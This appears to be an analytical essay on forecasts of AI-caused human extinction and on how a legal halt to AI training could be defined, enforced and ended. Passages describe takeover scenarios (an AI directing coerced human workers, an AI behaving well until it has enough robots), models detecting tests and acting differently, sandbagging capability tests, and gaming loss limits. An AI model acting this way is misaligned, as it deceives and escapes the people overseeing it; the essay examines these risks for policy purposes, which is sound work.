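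An AI would need far fewer machines to take power from humans permanently than to drive them extinct. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work. Lee thought this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would take tens of millions of workers, while Cotra wondered whether thousands might be enough. In either case the AI would depend on its workers, which would give it a strong reason to keep them alive but wouldn't stop it from coercing them.

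Mass death could also happen within a few years, because an AI doesn't need a robot economy to help design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Tallinn said in April that before anyone builds a superintelligence, there might be a system that is barely able to sustain itself or do massive damage but is tempted to try. If such a system overestimated its abilities and killed the people who maintained it, it would probably break down before it had killed everyone.

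Most of the steps that would turn either disaster into extinction are slow. Companies can automate office work and AI research in a few years, because software is easy to copy. Replacing the people in mines, power stations and chip factories would take much longer, even if production of the necessary machines grew as fast as production of comparable machines ever has. Making the greenhouse gases in RAND's study would require chemical plants on a huge scale, and the planet would then take time to heat up.

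Tallinn could be wrong about the date of extinction and still be right that governments have only a few years to act. If people lost control of AI in 2029 and the last of them died in 2045, governments would have had to act before 2029 to prevent extinction.

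## How likely extinction is, and how soon

Tallinn says he would expect extinction if nobody acts, which implies a chance above 50%. Expert panels and most of the AI researchers who warned about extinction in 2026 give far lower figures. But the estimates often measure different things. Some cover a decade and others a century, only a few assume that governments do nothing, and several count disasters that most people would survive.

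### Turning the warning into a number

For extinction to happen the way Tallinn describes, AI must automate its own development, people must lose control of it, and extinction must follow, all within a few years. The chance of all three is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each step has an 80% chance, the combined chance is 51%, just enough to justify the word "expect". At 50% each it is 12.5%, and at 30% each it is 2.7%.

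The steps don't have to be equally likely. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI will automate its own development in time, and 90% sure that people would then lose control. To think extinction more likely than not, that person would still have to believe that loss of control had at least a 62% chance of leading to extinction within the period. This last step is the hardest to defend, because the machines needed to keep AI running without people would have to multiply so quickly.

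Multiplying like this tends to give too low an answer, partly because it treats several routes to extinction as one. For example, a group could use AI to design a pathogen before AI had automated much of its own development. If the main route has a 12.5% chance, and other routes would cause extinction in 4% of the cases where the main one doesn't, the total chance of extinction is 16%.

The method also tempts people to set every factor too low. Few people like to give a prediction a 90% chance, so they write 75% to be safe. When three such factors are multiplied, the result falls from 73% to 42%. People also easily forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about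 2%. Trump won the nomination, and one problem with the estimate was that a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he first seemed. Similarly, if AI did automate its own development within two years, pessimists would have been right about a lot, and their worries about control would deserve more weight.

Skipping the multiplication is no better, since a vivid story can make a long chain of events feel more likely than it is.

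### Tallinn's odds in April and December

In April, an interviewer on Manifold asked Tallinn for his "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He declined to give one, partly because he didn't want to undermine his own efforts to lower it. But he said that if he stopped working on AI risk and spent his time on something like dancing, his hobby, people would probably be "80% doomed or something".

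Tallinn's 80% figure is imprecise because he gave no date, and "doomed" could include a future in which people survive without any power. He probably didn't reach the figure by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Three equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 93% to give 80%, and he had just said he was not 90% sure of any of his claims about timing.

Still, it helps to show whether he changed his mind. In April, Tallinn gave 80% for a hypothetical in which only he stops working on the problem, while governments, companies and other campaigners carry on. In December he described a worse world, in which nobody acts. If "doomed" means the same thing in both cases and there is no deadline, his figure for the second world should be at least 80%. So he seems to have already thought the danger was very large in April, though he sounded less certain then.

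Tallinn's deadline is recent. In April he would say only that the time left was "probably years, not decades", and that he mostly deferred to Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on the *AI 2027* scenario, who have since moved their dates forward.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three or four weeks before the interview, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By 10 November, according to the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a more advanced milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather keep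 its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

*AI 2027* puts roughly three years between the automation of coding and human extinction. Adding that to Kokotajlo's April date gives 2031, and adding it to 2027 gives 2030. Either could be "a few years" from now. Tallinn's December forecast is therefore about what one would expect from someone who was already very worried in April and kept following the same forecasters.

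His deadline is therefore only as reliable as theirs, which shifts a lot. The November update relies heavily on METR's assessment of Anthropic, including its tentative estimate of how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had judged that progress was behind it. They also published the update in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

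### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In a post on X, he wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

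Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, Axios reported.

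Critics complained that Coxon had given the public nothing to act on. Forlini wrote that Coxon had offered no evidence, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that Coxon had not revealed any specific wrongdoing. Forlini did credit him for surrendering his Anthropic shares, which the company was about to list, and for making it easier for other researchers to speak.

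The criticism is fair if the post was an accusation of misconduct. But Coxon's central claim was about what his colleagues believed, and two of them confirmed it almost immediately under their own names. Their confirmation is good evidence that the fear is sincere but much weaker evidence that it is justified, because Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about extinction. Marks's remark about seniority has the same problem, since senior staff may be more worried because they know more or because the most worried people joined first.

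Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it would be reckless to ignore people who could see unreleased models. Both points seem right. Researchers at AI companies know more than outsiders about how quickly models are improving, but they have no special knowledge of how long it would take an AI to replace the world's miners and power-station workers.

Hubinger's figure is also much lower than Tallinn's. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over ten years comes to about 3% in the first three years and 5% in the first five. These are minimums, because Hubinger said "more than" 10%. He also wasn't assuming that nobody acts. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% overall and 51% if governments do nothing. If extinction can happen only when they do nothing, there must be about an 80% chance that they act and succeed. Tallinn can hardly believe that, since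 he says governments are "nowhere". Unless Hubinger's real figure is several times 10%, the two men disagree about how likely extinction is if governments do nothing.

### Who comes closest to Tallinn, and who rejects the idea

Other well-known figures have given estimates closer to Hubinger's. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction.

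The forecast closest to Tallinn's is from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a report that Williams put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The report appeared on a cryptocurrency news site, so the wording may not be exact. Klainerman also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk at about 50% without giving a period. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, places Tallinn at "the extreme end" of the debate, which is accurate, though he is not alone there.

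Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave no number. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he wrote that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Semafor reported. If anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". Tallinn's forecast goes further because it treats the deaths as expected, not just possible, and includes everyone.

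Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, rejects the argument at a much earlier step. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has long argued that language models don't really understand the physical world and can't plan, and that engineers will be able to build limits into the systems that eventually do both. Tallinn said on Manifold that he wasn't sure, but thought LeCun's position had shifted to something like nothing bad happening within five years. If Tallinn was right, LeCun now mainly disputes the timing, though Tallinn's "few years" would probably all fall within those five.

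Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran global affairs at Meta until 2025, told the BBC in July 2023 that the models of the time were in many ways "quite stupid". That was reasonable then, but it doesn't describe models that now write most of Anthropic's code. LeCun's doubts about planning are also much less convincing now that models can work on their own for hours. His point about the physical world is still persuasive, since robots struggle with ordinary manual work.

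### What surveys and panels have found

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry, as well as "superforecasters", who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round held between 19 May and 10 June, in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people died within five years.

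The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if progress is slow. "Rapid" meant that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, while "slow" meant that it was still only a capable assistant.

Tallinn's forecast is at least 50 times the experts' 2030 figure for rapid progress, even though extinction is far worse than the catastrophe they were considering. Timing explains some of the gap. AI might not reach the "rapid" level until 2030, leaving almost no time for a catastrophe that year, so the 2050 figure is a fairer comparison. The experts also allowed for government action, giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Even if such a restriction removed the danger completely,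 the risk without it would only double, to about 10% by 2050.

Some panelists thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. Tallinn could partly accept that reason for their low estimates, because his forecast assumes there will be no such protections. But it can't explain the whole difference, and most of these experts evidently think that even very capable AI would be much less dangerous than he does.

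Older surveys gave similar figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave figures far above 5%.

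For the 2026 study, audience members answered an adapted version of that question before a public event at Harvard University, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and their version of the question included the word "unimpeded", which probably made it more like Tallinn's conditional forecast. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023. Estimates can depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

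The table shows how differently people have framed their forecasts.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, April 2026 | "Doomed" | Not given | He stops working on AI risk | About 80% |
| Tallinn, December 2026 | Extinction | "The next few years" | Nobody acts | Above 50%, from "expect" |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70%, reportedly |
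| Irving | Extinction | Not given | None given | About 50% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | Above 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Not given | None given | 10% to 20% |
| LEAP experts | More than 10% of people die | By 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Not given | None given | 5% |

A government could take the danger seriously without accepting Tallinn's number. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". Axios makes the same point by noting that almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Even a 1% chance of killing 10% of the world's people means about 8 million expected deaths.

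### When human-level AI might arrive

Forecasts of human-level AI are mainly evidence about whether AI will automate its own development in time. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has publicly put the chance of "Minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 at 50% or more. By this he means AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do.

LEAP's experts gave a much later date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a round from April and May, reports that they gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. If it did, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

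Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 could come from different definitions of AGI. LEAP's AGI has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation. Most of the panel also has to agree that it exists. A system could meet Legg's definition years before it met this one, and it could automate AI research without being better than a good lawyer or accountant.

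Kokotajlo's group publishes its calculations, which makes it easier to see where a date comes from. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) begins with *S*, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at AI companies. If AI gives no help, *S* is 1. The simplest version of the model assumes that *S* − 1 doubles at regular intervals and that an automated coder arrives when *S* reaches 20. The waiting time is then:

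doubling time × log₂(19 / (*S* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that *S* was 2 in August and that *S* − 1 doubled every five months. At that rate, the required 4.2 doublings would take 21 months, until May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a higher speed-up and, after a correction for one unusually strong model, a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The dates below use the same formula with other starting points.

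| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 (Kokotajlo's rough lower bound) | April 2030 | March 2029 |

The dates span nearly three years because nobody has measured the speed-up well. The group's full model, in which the doubling time shrinks, gives somewhat earlier dates than this formula. It also includes estimates based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete. Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave similar answers, but he had chosen the inputs to all of them himself. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, so, like Tallinn's, they would no longer apply if governments intervened.

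None of these milestones requires AI to run a mine or a chip factory. Even if Legg's Minimal AGI arrives in 2027, people may still have to run its power stations for many years.

### Which forecasts can be checked

Forecasters usually earn trust by making many predictions and being right about as often as they said they would be, which nobody can do with human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to transform society slowly, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price fire cover because many houses have burned down, but AI has no comparable record, and no accepted theory exists for calculating the risk.

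Waiting wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 60% chance by the end of 2031 and another gives it 1%. If people are still alive in 2032, the second forecaster looks better, but the first had given survival a 40% chance. Someone who had trusted them equally should still give the first about a 29% chance of having been right. If governments had acted in the meantime, survival would not test Tallinn's forecast at all.

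Forecasts about the years before a catastrophe are easier to test. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. With more data they raised this to 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. They were grading their own forecast, and the score depends on how they average the results. They also admitted some misses, such as the prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened. This is still a good record for such a detailed forecast, but it covers only the period before people lose control, so it gives little reason to trust the ending in which everyone dies.

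LEAP's panelists have been too cautious about near-term progress. In the spring, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks any AI model could complete with 80% success would take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts didn't expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. If the length doubles every four months, as Anthropic says it now does, models would have reached eight hours around October 2026.

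This is a good reason to doubt the panel's median date of 2050 for AGI. It matters less for the 5% chance of catastrophe, because that figure already assumes rapid AI progress, and experts who misjudge how fast AI will improve can still judge the effects of rapid progress correctly.

The next two years should provide better tests. If Kokotajlo's group is right, and nobody deliberately slows down, at least one AI company should be able to do without human researchers by about the end of 2027. Before that, independent measurements should show progress accelerating well beyond the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. If companies still depend on human researchers in 2029, Tallinn's deadline will look much less plausible.

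A large accident or attack involving AI would show that AI could do serious physical or economic harm, but it might also prompt government action that would make extinction less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and their answers imply roughly a 15% chance of one by 2031. A few years without such an event would not be very reassuring, because in *AI 2027* the AI behaves well until it has enough robots.

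Robot production may be the best test of the deadline. For 100 million robots to exist by the end of 2031, manufacturers would have to build about 10,000 useful ones in 2027, 100,000 in 2028 and a million in 2029. Anyone can compare those numbers with actual production each year. If production falls far short, extinction by 2031 would require an AI that needs far fewer robots or none, and people might have much less warning of that.

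## What a halt to training would have to specify

Tallinn asked developers to stop training models while people keep using existing ones. To write this into law, a government would have to decide which training counts, where to set the limit, who must obey it, how inspectors would check compliance and what would end the halt. A cap on the total computing power used to train a model would be the easiest limit to enforce, but a cap of 10^26 operations, a figure lawmakers have often used, would now miss many frontier models. A halt that did not restrict AI research might also do little to delay the danger.

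### Which training counts

The narrowest halt would cover only pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this could leave a large gap, because they find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for a company to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. That researcher could help build more capable AI, which is the process Tallinn wants to stop.

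The widest halt would cover all training, including fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. Many ordinary businesses would then be breaking the law, and developers would be unable to repair models still in use. For example, Anthropic reduced Mythos 5's biased reasoning with extra alignment training, which a total ban would have prevented. An exemption for safety training could also allow training that makes models more dangerous, because a single reinforcement learning run can make a model both more honest and better at hacking.

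In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft treaty from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 for later training of an existing model. Developers could still make small fixes, but they couldn't run reinforcement learning on the scale that frontier companies now use.

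The law would also have to add up the computing power used to train a model at different times. Otherwise a company could train a model for a month, declare it finished, and resume training the next day as if it were a new one. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, avoids this by counting the original training together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Training a small model on a large model's answers is harder to deal with, because the small model benefits from the computing power that went into the large one, but its own total may be tiny.

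### A limit on computing power

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter the model uses for each fragment of text it processes. A model that uses 150 billion parameters and processes 45 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13), or 4 × 10^25 operations. A regulator can check that figure against the number of chips and the length of the run, and refuse permission before a dangerous model exists.

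The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, a Biden executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws largely rested on the assumption that more capable AI would come from more pretraining. Companies were already turning to reasoning models, whose extra computation on each answer doesn't count as training compute.

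In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed less than 10^26 operations to train, and many had needed far less. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, 2026). So a ban on training above 10^26 operations would have let Anthropic make most of its 2026 models.

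The disclosure worried backslashN because many plans for an international agreement depend on monitoring the large groups of chips that frontier training requires. If a strong model needs fewer chips, a secret project is easier to hide. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, had used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov also estimated that methods introduced in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company using the new methods could match it with 10^26.

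Under that estimate, any fixed cap would weaken quickly. If methods became three times as efficient every year, then after a little over four years 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^26 today. A government could lower the cap each year to compensate, but it would have to keep measuring efficiency, and the companies it was regulating would hold the best evidence.

MIRI's much lower cap allows for some of this. It would prevent anyone from repeating the training of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2022. That is a reasonable place to start for a halt, as opposed to a slowdown, because a cap that lets companies repeat what they did last year will probably let them surpass it soon.

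### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki suggested another measure in November. He wanted companies to agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. This would pace AI development rather than halt it. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a post by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

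Pachocki's September call for limits had no numerical trigger, duration or agreed enforcement, as Mink pointed out in The Rundown, an AI newsletter. His November essay was more specific. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his prediction that new transformative capabilities will appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically assigns a probability of one half to the correct next fragment of text. Pachocki said he didn't know what the new capabilities would be, and he did not propose 0.70 as the limit.

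At the pace Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI since February, loss would fall from GPT-4.5's level to 0.70 in about 14 months, which leaves little time to agree on a rule.

Loss has an advantage over computing power because it falls when methods improve. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz preferred loss because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Cotra called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a regulator could step in before the model reaches its full ability.

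Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Dina reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and its o3 about 0.902, so GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's own measure of general ability and GPT-4.5 only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If losses below 0.89 had been barred, OpenAI would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have gone ahead with o3.

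Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. A less obvious method would be to give a probability of one in a billion to just 25 of every 10,000 fragments. This would raise the average loss by about 0.05, enough to take it from 0.70 to 0.75.

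An auditor could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little more training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think this might be manageable, but they also see cases where it would be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have good reasons to train its model to predict several fragments at once, which could change its loss. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game.

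The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the riskier way to improve a model. This objection is convincing even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in which limits its competitors accept. Anthropic's evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to recent incidents supports it, and companies respond to any partial ban by doing more of what is still allowed.

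Regulators could compare companies' models by measuring loss per character on a shared test, which Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily create. Loss per fragment depends on how each company splits text. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more fragments than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per fragment. Suppose OpenAI's model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.70, and Anthropic's splits it into 350 with an average of 0.50. Both total 175, so the models predict the passage equally well. But if the limit were 0.60 per fragment, only Anthropic would have to stop.

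Pachocki had acknowledged some of these problems, including the gap after pretraining. Kaplan wanted companies to track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as loss. With those additions, the two scientists' positions are fairly close. Their exchange shows that loss could be a useful warning sign as part of a larger system, but would poorly define what Tallinn wants to stop.

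### A limit on capability

A limit on what a finished model can do addresses the danger most directly. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out such a scheme. Developers test each model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. They resume only after analysing the danger and putting adequate precautions in place.

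But once every leading model scores 98% on a capability test, the test can no longer show which one is more dangerous. Regulators then have to write a harder test and argue about where to set the new limit. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test deliberately. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as several did in 2026. Testing a finished model also comes after the training that the law was meant to prevent. Regulators could ask for tests during training, but they would then have to trust the company to stop in time.

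The example below applies different limits to the same imaginary run. A company has pretrained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and the model has a loss of 0.88 on a shared test. The company then uses another 3 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which raises the model's score on a general measure of ability from 140 to 155.

| Rule | Would it stop the run? | When would a regulator know? |
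|---|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations in total | No, the total is 7 × 10^25 | Before the run |
| MIRI draft: later training capped at 10^23 | Yes, the run is 300 times too large | Before the run |
| No pretraining loss below 0.70 | No, and reinforcement learning doesn't change the figure | Before the run |
| No capability score above 150 | Yes, once the score passes 150 | During or after the run |
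| No further training of any model | Yes | Before the run |
| No training of new models | Only if the law counts the result as a new model | Before the run, if the law defines "new" |

Suppose a competitor gets the same result with methods three times as efficient. Its total falls to about 2.3 × 10^25, but the model would still fail the capability test and exceed MIRI's limit by a factor of 100. A practical halt would use a low cap on computing power as its main rule, because regulators can apply it before anything dangerous exists, and would use capability tests to find out when the cap has become too high.

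### Who would have to stop

A cap on computing power applies to training runs, so it doesn't need a list of companies. Most universities and small firms would fall below the cap, as would a hospital training a program to read X-rays. A list of named developers would be simpler to write, but it would miss a new company, a government laboratory or a military project.

A halt would be harder to enforce for models that anyone can download. Their developers can't recall them, and under Tallinn's proposal people could keep using them. Anyone with enough chips could also keep training them. A law could forbid such training above a certain scale, but inspectors would have to look for it in every data centre, including those owned by companies that have never built a model.

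The halt would also need to apply wherever companies can rent chips. If it covered only the United States and Britain, an American developer could train in a data centre elsewhere. Scher and colleagues therefore designed their treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would also try to keep AI chips away from non-members.

A halt would also have to define Tallinn's exception for existing models. Anthropic uses Claude for much of its own research. If "in use" includes that work, Claude could continue developing better ways to train its successor during the halt.

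### How inspectors would check

Verification is easiest for very large training runs because they need so much equipment. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A company that wanted to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 32,000 of them, drawing roughly 45 megawatts with cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. Reaching 10^24 in the same time would take only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt. A low cap therefore stops more of the dangerous training, but violations of it are much easier to hide.

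Chip records are the best place to start, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Governments could require chipmakers to record every sale and owners to report each chip's location. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Records would miss smuggled chips and chips sold before record-keeping began, and they can't show what a chip is doing.

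Inspectors in data centres could find that out, but Tallinn's exception makes their job harder. It would let chips keep running to serve customers, and much of reinforcement learning looks the same as serving customers, because the model spends most of its time producing answers. Inspectors would need to know whether anyone was using those answers to change the model.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in the 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters, and developers would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the records were true. If a company hid forbidden training in 2% of its recorded computing time and inspectors checked 200 randomly chosen pieces, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. The method works only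 on chips the inspectors know about.

Power use can reveal a large undeclared data centre. Satellites can photograph its cooling equipment, and electricity companies know how much power it consumes. Neither method could detect a few hundred chips in an ordinary office building, or distinguish forbidden training from permitted use.

Whistleblowers can report things that machines can't measure, such as a plan to cheat on a capability test. Their usefulness depends on how many people know about a violation. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 50 people has a 64% chance of being exposed that year, while a project with five people has a 10% chance. As AI takes over more research, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

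Outside evaluators working inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to take in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The company also began publishing figures on how it divides its computing power, how well it oversees its AI agents and how much of its AI research is done by AI. Regulators could use such figures to spot a company that claims to have stopped training while its research computers stay busy. For now Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit, so a law would have to give evaluators a right of entry.

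None of these methods is reliable alone, but a cheat would have to get past all of them. A large secret training run would probably be caught, but a small one might not be, and the range of dangerous capabilities a small run can produce will grow as training methods improve.

### When the halt would end

In March 2023 Tallinn helped with an open letter, published by the Future of Life Institute, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. But the letter didn't define "more powerful", so a moratorium would have been hard to enforce.

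In April 2026, Tallinn told Manifold why the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. The institute wanted to give society time to react to GPT-4. It had debated internally whether to name a period, and did so partly because a missed deadline would make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July 2023. The outcome supported Tallinn's point about voluntary pauses, but it also showed that a short pause is easy to wait out or ignore.

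In October 2025 the institute replaced the date with conditions. Its statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. A prohibition with these conditions can't expire before the problem is solved. But the statement did not specify who would measure the consensus or how broad it had to be, and some scientists may never agree. The proposed prohibition also covered only superintelligence, so companies could keep training anything they believed fell short of that. Tallinn's new request goes further because it would stop the training itself.

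Pachocki's end condition is narrower and easier to apply. He suggested waiting for a specific advance in monitoring, such as a successor to the programs that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. People could check whether such a tool existed, but it would be much harder to tell whether it worked on more capable models before anyone trained one.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's article, argued that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume training, even if it is safe. The arithmetic supports this. To be 95% confident that a model does something catastrophic less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million tasks without a failure.

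If the halt ends only on proof of safety, it could become permanent without anyone choosing that. If it ends on a set date, companies have little reason to solve anything before then. The halt would largely avoid both problems if it lasted a year and renewed automatically unless an independent body found that developers had met published conditions. That body could still be wrong, and both companies and campaigners would put it under heavy pressure. No outlet that covered the BBC interview reports which kind of ending Tallinn wants.

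### Chips and ideas that pile up

The main technical objection to a halt is that chipmakers would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods while it lasted. When the halt ended, companies would use all of these advances at once, and AI would improve in a few months by as much as it otherwise would have in a year or more. People would have less time to notice problems than if the companies had never stopped. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised a form of this objection to a cap on pretraining, arguing that companies could spend the wait looking for better training methods.

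How serious this is depends mostly on how much research continues during the halt. Suppose a dangerous model is 24 months away at the normal pace, and governments stop training for the first 12. Once they lift the halt, companies immediately apply whatever they learned and then continue at the normal pace.

| Research that continues during the halt | Progress released at once | Dangerous model arrives after |
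|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12 months' worth | 24 months |
| Half | 6 months' worth | 30 months |
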